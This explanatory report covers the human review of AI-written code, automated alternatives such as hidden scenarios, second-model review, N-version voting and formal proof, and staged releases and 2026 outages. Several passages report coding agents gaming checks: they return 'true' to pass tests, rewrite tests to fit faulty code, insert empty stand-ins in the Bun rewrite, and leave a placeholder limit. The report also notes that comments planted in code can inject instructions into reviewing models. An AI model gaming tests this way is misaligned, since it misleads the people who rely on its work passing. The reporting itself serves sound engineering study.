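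These figures give a rare estimate of *u*, the fraction of AI-written code that no person reads or approves. By April 2026, AI wrote about 90% of the company's pull requests, and 32% of all pull requests had no human reviewer. If AI-written pull requests went unreviewed at the same rate as the rest, up to 29% of the company's pull requests were written by AI and shipped without a person reading or approving them. The true share is lower if developers read their agents' work before submitting it, which the records do not cover.

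### Why reverts stayed flat

Despite this, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the seven days after an AI-written change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. The gap between these two increases is small enough to be chance, so these developers seem to have been busier overall rather than spending more of their effort on repairs.

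This is evidence against the fear that quality collapses as soon as people read less of the code. But a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a fault, and a fault can go unnoticed for much longer than the 14 days that the longest check covered. That check also missed repairs by anyone other than the original author, and it could not tell whether a fix touched the same file. The company may have used AI for safer changes. The study also had no data on outages, so a change that took the service down for an hour counted the same as one that misspelled a button's label.

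The totals are also less reassuring than the rates. The researchers estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts and 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before. The extra fixes may have repaired old defects or new ones, and the records don't distinguish between them.

The researchers call the company "an unusually favorable site" for adopting AI. It paid for the tools without limiting their use, encouraged experiments and had many new repositories. Output rose by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. A bank with 30-year-old software should expect to benefit less, and its reviewers may have a harder job.

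### What reviewers say

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of the respondents, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier. Some 60% said they met changes that were too large more often, and 13% said less often. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. Nearly half (49%) said that code authors were more often unable to explain their own changes, and 26% said this happened less often.

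One interviewee described an AI-written fix to a mail program that solved the reported problem but broke the way users normally viewed their mail. The team noticed the breakage only after merging the fix. Such a change can pass its tests, and a reviewer who doesn't know how people use the program won't see what is wrong.

AI had improved some things. More respondents said that missing context in descriptions had become rarer than said it had become more common. AI review tools were popular too, with 78% saying they improved the quality of review and 4% saying they made it worse. Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to turn to AI. More than half of respondents said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time.

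The survey responses are opinions, and their comparisons with the past rely on memory. Only 9% of the people invited responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Still, the survey's main finding, that reviewers have more to read and review it less closely, matches He and colleagues' records.

Public projects, by contrast, may be moving toward more human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the agent-written pull requests merged on GitHub in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. However, in 40% of cases the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had asked for it. Agents' work gets more scrutiny than people's if that counts as independent review, and less if it doesn't. Volunteer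 projects also aren't under orders from executives to double their output.

### Much more code, slightly more software

If people are the bottleneck, AI should increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) tested this using GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Using all the tools, including agents that work unattended, raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases rose by only 30%.

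Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to extra code being a poor substitute for human effort at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work. In a simplified version of their model with one human stage and equal weights, output is (½*c*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3), where *c* is the amount of code and *h* is the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1. Doubling the code without adding human effort raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

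Other things could explain part of the gap. Agents tend to write wordier code, a team may put more changes into each release, and the data leave out most private software. But if human checks account for much of the gap, they limit how many new faults reach users as well as how many new features do. A company that removes the checks to release faster loses that protection.

### When nobody understands the code

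An AI reviewer may find a defect, but the team learns nothing from the review unless somebody also reads the code or the comments. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "comprehension debt" for the loss of understanding that can build up this way. It causes no problems on the day of the merge, and the team is likely to notice it first when there is an outage, when the program needs a major change or when an experienced colleague leaves.

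Suppose 12 defects a month disrupt the shop's service. A programmer who knows the code needs one hour to restore service, and one who has never seen it needs four. If one defect in ten is in code that nobody knows, customers have 15.6 hours of disruption a month. If half the defects are in such code, customers have 30 hours, even though the number of defects and the revert rate stay the same.

The refund fault that appears only on 29 February might surface three years after the merge, when the programmer who requested the code has left. An agent could probably explain what the code does, but it could not reliably explain why the shop wanted it that way unless someone had written that down. Some people interviewed by Newman and colleagues already have this trouble with new code. When one of them asks programmers whether they meant to include something, the answer is often no.

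It is unclear how serious the loss is. Companies have always had old, human-written code that nobody understands. In a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, developers who took over code written with AI's help found it no harder to maintain. Newman and colleagues' respondents split 43% to 38% on whether review had become less valuable for understanding the code, a gap too small to be conclusive. But 62% said that review felt less like mentoring than before, while 19% disagreed. Junior programmers who learn less from review may later become weaker reviewers.

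A team can watch for the problem by counting how many people could repair each part of its software without help. If only one person could repair the payment code, the team may be unable to fix a failure while that person is on holiday.

### Choosing what people read

The simplest remedy is to make each change smaller. If a 600-line pull request is split into six, a reviewer can finish each part in one sitting and the team can undo one part without losing the rest, though the total amount of reading stays the same. About six in ten respondents who had seen a team block oversized changes ranked this among the two most helpful measures they knew. Among those who had seen a team assign more people or hours to review, about one in three ranked that measure in their top two.

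Code authors can also check their own work, with or without an AI reviewer, before asking a colleague to read it. Of all the changes to how teams work, respondents most often chose this one as the most helpful. It returns the job of understanding the code to the person who asked the AI for it, though an author who doesn't understand the change will miss any problems the AI misses.

A team that still has too much to read can rank changes by risk, using the same criteria as for any delegated decision, such as how much harm an error would do and how long it would go unnoticed. For example, the eight developers might sort their 120 weekly pull requests into 20 that affect payments or customer data, 50 ordinary ones and 50 routine ones. If they spent an hour on each of the first 20 and 20 minutes on each ordinary one, they would have 200 minutes left, or four minutes for each routine change, which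 is hardly enough to read it.

Another choice is to limit output to what people can review. If each review takes 40 minutes, 40 hours of reviewing a week covers 60 pull requests. A limit makes the team decide which changes are worth having and helps reviewers keep understanding the code. It also delays useful repairs, and a company may not keep it for long if its rivals have no such limit.

Alternatively, the team can let most routine changes through without review. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. The team of eight could use its last 200 minutes each week to properly review five of the 50 routine changes, chosen at random. After 60 weeks it would have checked 300. If reviewers found no serious faults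 in them, the team could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its routine changes had a serious fault that its reviewers can recognise. The mail program's fix might have passed even a proper review, because it looked like an ordinary repair.

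## Approving code that no person reads

A team that merges changes without human review needs another way to catch faults, such as tests, a second AI model, or formal proof, which shows mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule. Some engineers think these checks can already replace human reviewers.

### The case against human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that letting AI write code and having people review it is a dead end. A model can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain a subtle error that a person reading them is unlikely to spot. Checking the code properly takes so much effort that reviewers approve it because it looks tidy and passes its tests, and their approval gives false assurance. He also argues that human review can't keep pace with the agents. He proposes that an independent agent review the code and call in a person only when the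 agent is uncertain or the change is risky.

He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code that a named person must answer for. Much of the software that payment systems and hospitals rely on would fall into one of these groups.

Monperrus offers no new data. His main evidence is the rise in agents' scores on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports, from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But an agent passes that benchmark when its fix satisfies the project's tests, while reviewers are supposed to find what the tests miss. His criticism of human review is more convincing, since many of the approvals in He and colleagues' records came without a comment, but it doesn't show that automated checks are good enough.

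Monperrus also concedes several weaknesses. An AI reviewer may approve code it has misunderstood without expressing any doubt. Models from the same family may miss the same defects. An attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing model in a comment or other text in the code, and nobody has fully solved that problem. To reduce missed defects, he suggests requiring several independent agents to agree, which helps only if their mistakes are independent.

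### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM's team does not let people review code. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, explains how the team came to replace ordinary tests. Its agents made little progress without tests, but took shortcuts once they had them. A function that always returns "true" passes any test that expects "true". An agent that can edit the tests can also rewrite them to match faulty code.

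The team now starts with a specification and a set of scenarios. Each scenario describes, from beginning to end, something a user wants to do. For software that manages staff access, one scenario might be that a new employee in finance can open the budget but not the payroll. The team often stores scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agent can't see them.

Agents then write the program and run it against simulated copies of the outside services it depends on, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. Willison reports that agents also built these copies, working from the services' public documentation, and that the copies had to work with the popular software libraries programmers use to connect to the real services. Simulated users can play through thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures too dangerous to cause on a live service.

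Finally, the team measures satisfaction, which is the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user. A model helps judge the runs, and the agents keep revising the program until the results are good enough.

An average can hide a serious fault. Suppose the team has 200 scenarios and runs each one 50 times. If the program always fails the scenario in which a dismissed employee should lose access, but passes all the others, satisfaction is still 99.5%. The program therefore has to pass some scenarios every time, whatever its average.

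Hidden scenarios also become less useful the more they are reused. Each time the agents learn that a scenario has failed and revise the program, they get some information about what that scenario contains. After enough rounds, the program may handle those 200 scenarios well and others badly. A fresh set that the team runs once, just before release, gives a fairer estimate.

The simulated services can also be wrong. If agents misread Slack's documentation, the same mistake may appear in both the product and the copy of Slack, and every scenario will still pass. Checking the copies against existing libraries reduces this risk, because those libraries already work with the real services.

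McCarthy gives no figures for defects or outages, so outsiders can't tell how well the factory works. Willison found it notable that the team was building security software this way, since a fault in access permissions can let the wrong people in. McCarthy suggests that teams using this method spend at least $1,000 a day on AI models for each engineer, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. With that money, many companies could hire another engineer to read the code.

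### What a strong test suite made possible at Bun

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and Anthropic has owned it since December 2025. In May 2026 its creator used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation in detail. The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Zig programmers have to manage the computer's memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler, the program that turns source code into runnable software, rejects many of these mistakes.

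Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Typically one translated a file, two looked for faults in the translation, and a fourth applied the corrections. The copies then worked through the failures in Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. Willison calls it crucial that the tests were in a third language, TypeScript, because they could then check a version of Bun written in any language.

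After 11 days the new version passed every test on all six platforms, and Sumner merged about a million lines of code. The AI use cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

The agents took shortcuts here too. When the goal was to make the code compile, Claude put empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile. Sumner also noticed long comments justifying workarounds, and told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. He says both problems stopped within hours.

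By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. One came from a temporary value that an agent had left in the code. The agent wrote 64 instead of 2,048 and added a comment that a later stage would supply the real number. As a result, Bun could store only about 270,000 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the limit. The tests evidently included no project that large. Another regression appeared only in the version that users receive, because Rust removes certain checks from finished software and one of those checks also contained code that the program needed.

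Other people also found faults. Two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) described a public bug report about a function marked as safe that could leave the program using memory that was no longer valid. *2026 W20* (2026), a log of that week's changes to Bun, lists a serious memory fault in another part of the program. *GC fixes, resolver hardening, and CI guardrails*, from the same site, records 36 security fixes in one day, but not whether the translation caused any of the problems.

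The translation also fixed 128 bugs in the old version. When Claude Code switched to the new version in June, "barely anyone noticed", according to Sumner, who works for the company that sells the model. The 19 regressions amount to about one per 53,000 lines added. But people had used the new code for less than eight weeks, and the full release had not yet come out.

Bun's translation is only partly an example of code that no person reads, because Sumner watched the agents' work for most of the 11 days and read much of the code beside the original. The task also suited automatic checking unusually well, since the old program showed how the new one should behave. A new feature has no earlier version to compare with, so somebody has to write its tests from scratch.

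### Passing the test without doing the job

Suppose the online shop asks an agent for a program that pays refunds only within 30 days of delivery. The shop supplies two tests, which check that the program refunds an order delivered 10 days ago and refuses one delivered 60 days ago. A program with a 45-day limit passes both tests, as does one that recognises the two test orders and gives the expected answers.

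Hidden tests with different orders would expose the program that memorised the answers, and a test on day 31 would expose the wrong limit. These tests would miss a fault that nobody thought to test for, such as refunding both the buyer of a gift and the person who returned it.

The shop can measure how thorough its tests are with mutation testing, which means putting small faults into a working program and counting how many the tests detect. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, prepared tests for 224 programming problems and refined them until they ran nearly every line of several correct solutions. The tests still missed about 14% of the deliberate faults, although some of those faults had no effect on the results.

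### A second model as reviewer

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss a fault with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that they miss faults independently and 1 means that they always miss the same ones. The probability that both miss a fault is

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that both reviewers miss a fault if they are independent, and the second is the extra risk from their shared blind spots. If each reviewer misses 20% of serious faults, then out of 100 such faults, 4 reach users when *r* is 0, 12 when *r* is 0.5, and 20 when *r* is 1. When *r* is 1, the second reviewer catches no faults that the first missed.

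*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) tested whether a different model makes a better second reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, including programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 64 of the 150 errors (43%). One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 (57%).

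Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. Both models missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent. The formula, adjusted for the two models' different miss rates, gives a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses.

GPT-5.4 may also have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. On the 29 pieces of work where Song could compare the two approaches, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. But on programs alone, Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms.

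The size of the improvement is uncertain because Song worked alone, used software to decide which planted errors each review had found, and could not verify the original records of Claude's reviews. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in three rounds of reviews of the same material, which counts against Monperrus's claim that agents' reviews are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result.

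A second model may also lack the information it needs to recognise a fault. Zietsman (2026) gave four AI reviewers five short programs that each broke a specialist rule, without telling them the rules. Each reviewer examined each program five times. All four found a fault in an electricity bill every time, but none ever noticed a broken rule about medical diagnosis codes. In another program, Zietsman had swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Claude called the swapped figures official in all five of its reviews.

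Five programs are too few to estimate a general miss rate, and Zietsman chose the faults to test this weakness. But no reviewer can check code against a rule it doesn't know. If the shop accepts returned Christmas gifts until the end of January, it has to tell the reviewing model, because the model couldn't have learned that policy in training.

### Writing the same program several times

Agents can also produce several versions of a program cheaply. A system can run three versions and use the answer that at least two agree on. Engineers call this N-version programming, and it works best when the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions fail on different inputs by having 27 programmers each write the same program. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

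*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents, which had to write a program that uses radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Of the 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language the researchers tried, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. The researchers then ran these 48 programs on a million inputs.

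Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. One requirement was to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Several versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous, so those versions wrongly reported that the points did not fit.

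Using another programming language often made no difference. Among 146 pairs of faulty versions in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single version to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. But one very poor version accounts for more than half of all the failures by individual versions. Without it, the single-version average would be about 173, so most of the improvement comes from outvoting that version.

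Voting eliminated every failure in 68% of the groups. The remaining groups failed on about 416 inputs on average, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. Voting therefore removed mistakes that only one version made, but when two versions in a group had made the same mistake, almost all the failures remained.

The shop might do better to test one version more thoroughly, since 27 of the 48 had no failures. The original 200 tests were too few to identify those 27, because a version that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. But Ron and colleagues could recognise failures only because they had a trusted program that gave the right answers, and voting is most useful when no such program exists.

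Nogueira and colleagues found smaller gains. They used twelve models, most of them small or fairly old, to solve contest problems. Combining five solutions by vote raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the solutions had failed independently. When all five solutions came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the possible improvement. The most reliable pair of models got 97% of problems right, while the better model in that pair got 98% on its own. Newer models would probably solve more of the problems, but a team should still check whether its best model alone is more reliable than a vote before paying to run and maintain several versions.

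### What formal proof guarantees

A formal proof can cover every possible input, while a test checks only one case. Someone writes a rule in precise logical language and then proves that the program can never break it. Software called a proof checker verifies each step, so a proof by an AI model is as trustworthy as one by a person.

Suppose the shop wants to guarantee that it never refunds more than a customer paid for an order. Let *P* be the amount the customer paid and *R* the total refunded so far. The program pays a new refund *x* only if *R* + *x* ≤ *P*, and then adds *x* to *R*. At the start *R* is zero, so *R* ≤ *P*. The check before each refund keeps *R* at or below *P*, so *R* ≤ *P* after any number of refunds.

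That proof assumes the program handles one refund at a time. If two requests for the same order arrive together, both might pass the check before either changes *R*, and the shop could refund too much. The shop has to make sure the assumption is true or prove the rule for simultaneous requests.

A proof also can't show that the shop chose the right rule. A program that never pays refunds satisfies *R* ≤ *P*, just as a function that always returns "true" can pass a badly designed test. The shop needs another rule requiring the program to refund eligible customers. If the shop wrongly counts the 30 days from when the parcel is sent, a program proven to follow that rule will refuse some customers who should receive refunds.

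Rust's compiler provides an easier but more limited form of proof by checking certain rules about memory every time a programmer compiles the code. But about 4% of Bun's Rust code is in sections where programmers have to vouch for operations that the compiler can't check. A mistake in one of those sections may also break the guarantee elsewhere in the code. The public bug report after Bun's merge concerned code that had been wrongly vouched for in this way.

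Proving that a whole program behaves correctly has taken an enormous amount of work. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that about 8,700 lines of an operating system's core met their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long. The project took around 20 person-years, with 11 spent on the proof and the rest on tools and methods. At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, a proof for the old version of Bun would take about 680 person-years.

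AI should reduce the work of writing proofs, because a model can try many and the checker will reject the invalid ones. People would still have to decide what the program should do and state it precisely. That is practical for a rule about account balances, but much harder for a requirement that a web page be easy to use. For now, full proofs make most sense for small components that rarely change and could do great harm if they failed, such as encryption or the core of an operating system.

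Even a correct proof covers only the part of the system it describes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 faults in three systems that researchers had proved correct. The faults came from mistakes in specifications, verification tools and assumptions about the surrounding software.

### Matching the check to the code

The shop could choose its checks according to what it already knows about the correct result.

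| Kind of code | Suitable automatic check | What a person should still examine |
|---|---|---|
| A translation of an existing program | The old tests, plus a comparison of both versions on real inputs | Any differences in the results |
| A staff holiday rota | Hidden scenarios and a second model | Complaints and a sample of changes |
| Limits on refunds or access to records | Proof of the main rules, with tests for the rest | The rules and the assumptions behind them |
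| A new returns policy | Tests based on the policy, and a second model that has a copy of it | The test cases, and the code if an error would be expensive |
| A small, critical calculation with no trusted answer | Several versions from different strong models | Cases where the versions disagree, and the specification |

The shop can combine these checks, and should prefer ones that are likely to miss different faults. If two reviewing models have no information about the Christmas returns policy, adding a third without it won't help, but a test suggested by the customer service manager might. An engineer should still read the code when a design will be hard to reverse or a change could send money to the wrong people.

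For other changes, the shop may get more from careful reading of the specification than of the code. If the returns policy takes up two pages and the program 5,000 lines, the manager can check every rule in the policy in an afternoon, without knowing how to program, and add the cases the agent would not know about.

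## Releasing changes so that one fault stays small

Some faults get past every reviewer, test and proof a team uses. The team can still limit the damage by releasing changes in stages and rolling them back if something breaks.

### How a staged release finds a fault

A company might install a new version for its own staff, then for 1% of users, then 10%, and finally everyone. At each stage it compares the trial group with users who still have the old version. If errors or delays in the trial group exceed a set limit, the release system automatically stops the release and may also restore the old version. Some changes also come with a feature flag, a switch that turns off the new code without installing anything.

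Suppose a payment service handles a million requests an hour, and its new version fails on one request in 10,000. If 1% of the traffic goes to the new version, it handles 10,000 requests an hour. The chance that at least one of them fails in the first hour is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, and within three hours the chance rises to 95%. About three requests will have failed by then, compared with 300 if everyone had received the new version at once.

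Smaller services need longer trials. If the online shop gets 10,000 requests an hour and sends 1% of them to a new version, it needs about 300 hours, or twelve and a half days, to reach the same 95%. If it sends 20%, it needs 15 hours. But the shop now releases about ten changes a day, so about six would be on trial at once, and when errors rose it would have to work out which change was responsible.

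These figures assume that a single failure stands out. If 20 requests in 10,000 already fail for ordinary reasons, such as expired cards, the fault raises that number only to 21. The payment service would then need about five days to have an 80% chance of detecting the fault, even with an alarm that goes off wrongly one time in 20.

A trial also tests only the conditions that occur during it. A fault that occurs only under heavy load may not appear in a quiet week, even with millions of users. To find it, the company has to overload some servers on purpose, using the same kinds of machine and mix of traffic as in production.

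Rolling back a release restores the old program but doesn't undo what the new one did, so mistaken refunds stay paid. If the new version changed the format of customer records, the old one may be unable to read them.

The release system itself can fail. In September 2020 Microsoft updated Azure Active Directory, the service that signs customers in to its products. Such updates normally go to a test group without customer data and then to four more groups over several days. A latent fault in the release system sent this one to every group at once, according to ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage*. Engineers knew of the problem within five minutes, but the automatic rollback failed because its records were corrupt, and they had to correct the settings by hand. Microsoft later expanded its rollback drills.

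### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

Two of the best-documented release failures did not involve AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the first in its 2013 order against Knight Capital, a stockbroking firm.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new trading code on its eight servers over several days. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work. The new code reused a marker on customers' orders that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it.

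Orders with the marker first arrived on the morning of 1 August. Seven servers handled them correctly, and the eighth ran Power Peg. That function should have stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count without retesting it. While handling 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes and traded 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million.

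Installing the code in stages had not helped, because no marked orders reached it until the last day. Before trading began, Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails that pointed to a Power Peg error, but nobody had set them up as alarms or acted on them. The engineers then tried to roll back the change by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

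CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. It released new versions of its program in stages, but it sent small data files describing new threats to all customers at once. On 19 July 2024 one of those files crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

According to CrowdStrike's root-cause report, the rules in these files could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the twenty-first, so the program never looked it up. The new file required a particular value, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. The software that checked the files missed the problem because it was written as if the program supplied all 21.

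CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed computers couldn't run long enough to receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. A trial on 1,000 computers would probably have exposed the fault within minutes, because it crashed computers rather than spoiling one request in 10,000. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages.

### The outages of November 2026

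The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued* counts seven major outages between 12 and 17 November 2026, four of which became central to an argument about AI. One of the seven hit United Airlines pilots' apps.

| Service | Date of failure | Latest official explanation | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12–13 November | A latent fault from July, exposed by heavy load and reduced capacity | Microsoft, 20 November |
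| US air traffic control | 13 November | A badly installed router that flooded the network | Federal Aviation Administration, 1 December (preliminary) |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug | The bank, 16 November |
| National Security Agency network | 17 November | Upgrades, after which some systems did not restart | Director of National Intelligence, 17–18 November |

### Microsoft 365

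The Microsoft failure began in a network gateway, a large group of servers that connect users to services such as Exchange Online email. In July Microsoft began installing a fix on those servers. ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reprints a statement by Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge, who said Microsoft released the fix in stages over several weeks and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

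The fix contained a hidden fault that, under certain loads, left tasks on a server stuck waiting for one another until the server stopped responding. Newer machines with more processor cores were affected most, but Microsoft had mainly tested less powerful ones, with a different mix of traffic.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* describes how the outage developed, based on Microsoft's report of 20 November. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States made the Teams chat service switch automatically to the gateway that also served Exchange Online. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. About 15 hours later, North American demand peaked and servers began to fail.

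A made-up example shows why it took a combination of events. Suppose a gateway has 100 servers and a total load of 70 units. Each server has a capacity of one unit but freezes if its load goes above 0.9. With 14 servers out of service, each of the others carries 0.81 units. If all 100 are working and Teams adds 14 units, each carries 0.84. The gateway can handle either event alone. Together they raise the load on each working server to 0.98, and servers start to freeze. Once ten have frozen, the remaining 76 would have to carry 1.1 units each, so they freeze too.

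Microsoft's traffic system spread the failure by moving users from frozen servers to working ones, which is usually the right response. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the damage, but a separate problem disabled them. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) applies that figure to North America, while Lamanna's statement applies it to the whole fleet.

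Microsoft's normal rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change that was already months old. They had worked on a recent change in July. The University of Toronto's *Microsoft 365 Service Degradation (North America)* (2026) records that Microsoft ended a smaller disruption that month by reverting a networking change. This time the engineers first had to find the fault. They needed about three hours to establish that the problem was missing servers and not a spike in traffic, and 15 hours to begin reversing the faulty change on part of the system.

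They also couldn't restart servers one at a time, because each would immediately face all the waiting traffic. In the invented example, the first ten servers to return would have to handle 84 units. Engineers instead took large groups of servers out of service, restarted them, installed the correction, restarted them again and slowly let users back in. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) puts the outage at 23 hours and 50 minutes. It reports problems in more than 70 countries, including cancelled operations at British hospitals, and cites a consultancy's estimate of $7 billion in losses. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that no email was lost.

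Microsoft changed its account of the missing capacity. On 16 November Lamanna blamed an unrelated issue from the previous day. The later report said the servers were out of service for routine operations while Microsoft installed its newest version. Releasing software therefore uses up spare capacity, and a company that releases more often may have less of it when something else goes wrong.

Microsoft plans to divide the gateway into smaller zones so that a failure in one can't overload the rest. It also plans to introduce load shedding, which means refusing some requests so that servers can handle the others.

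### The air traffic ground stop

On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped all departures from 3:54 to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Radar and communications had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, but airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

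The explanation changed several times. That evening Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed old switches, routers and copper wires, but he couldn't say why they had become overloaded on an ordinary day (Rose, Kim and Chappell, *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos*, 2026). Over the weekend the FAA traced the overload to new routers in Arkansas and Texas, which an FAA official said were making about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds (The Vanguard USA, *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers*, 2026).

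On 30 November L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre-optic cable. The next day the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a preliminary finding of "bad installation". According to Bedford, quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, an L3Harris technician tried and failed to install the Arkansas router on 21 October. The technician tried again on 13 November without knowing that the main fibre line was faulty. When the router wouldn't configure itself properly, he "forced it through", and it flooded the network over a backup copper line.

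Duffy told senators on 2 December that the router was sound and that the contractor, L3Harris, had made the error. He also admitted that the FAA should have supervised L3Harris better, and he asked his department's inspector general to investigate, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. The router makers' accounts don't support L3Harris's. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* cites a review by Cisco, which made the older routers, that found the two types can work together if integrated properly. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new ones, said its product had performed as L3Harris configured it.

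Blaming old equipment helped Duffy, who was asking Congress for $50 billion to replace it, and blaming incompatible routers shifts attention from the contractor's work. Still, the accounts since mid-November agree that new equipment overwhelmed old equipment, and none involves a security patch or AI.

The installation on 21 October had already failed once, which was a good reason to stop until someone knew why. L3Harris was also introducing the new routers gradually, with 400 installed and 69 in operation. A small trial group limits the damage only if its faults can't spread, but the new routers shared a network with the old ones, so a fault in one or two of them could disrupt most of the country.

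Bedford said a similar router failure in 2009 had led the FAA to adopt safeguards for such changes. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports that he told lawmakers he didn't think the safeguards had been effective. The FAA has since suspended installations and switched off, on more than 60 other routers, the feature that caused the flood.

### The banks and the NSA

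On 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble using their accounts and making payments for several hours. The bank blamed a software bug in systems at its own sites. An FBI official traced the disruption to a software release from earlier that morning, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. The release may have contained the bug, but neither explanation includes what the release was for.

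Viral posts claiming that four big banks had failed at once were probably wrong, as IBTimes UK's *Chase Bank Outage* shows. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints, received more than 4,700 about Chase by early afternoon and roughly 2,000 about Bank of America. Its users can't tell whose system has failed. A Bank of America customer paying a Chase customer, for example, would see the delay in her own bank's app. US Bank denied that its systems were directly affected. Wells Fargo's situation is less clear, because two broadcasters reported a notice on its website saying that online banking was unavailable.

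The next day the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, lost its internal network for classified information. The agency called this a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after urgent updates to PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. Updates are a form of maintenance, so both statements can be true.

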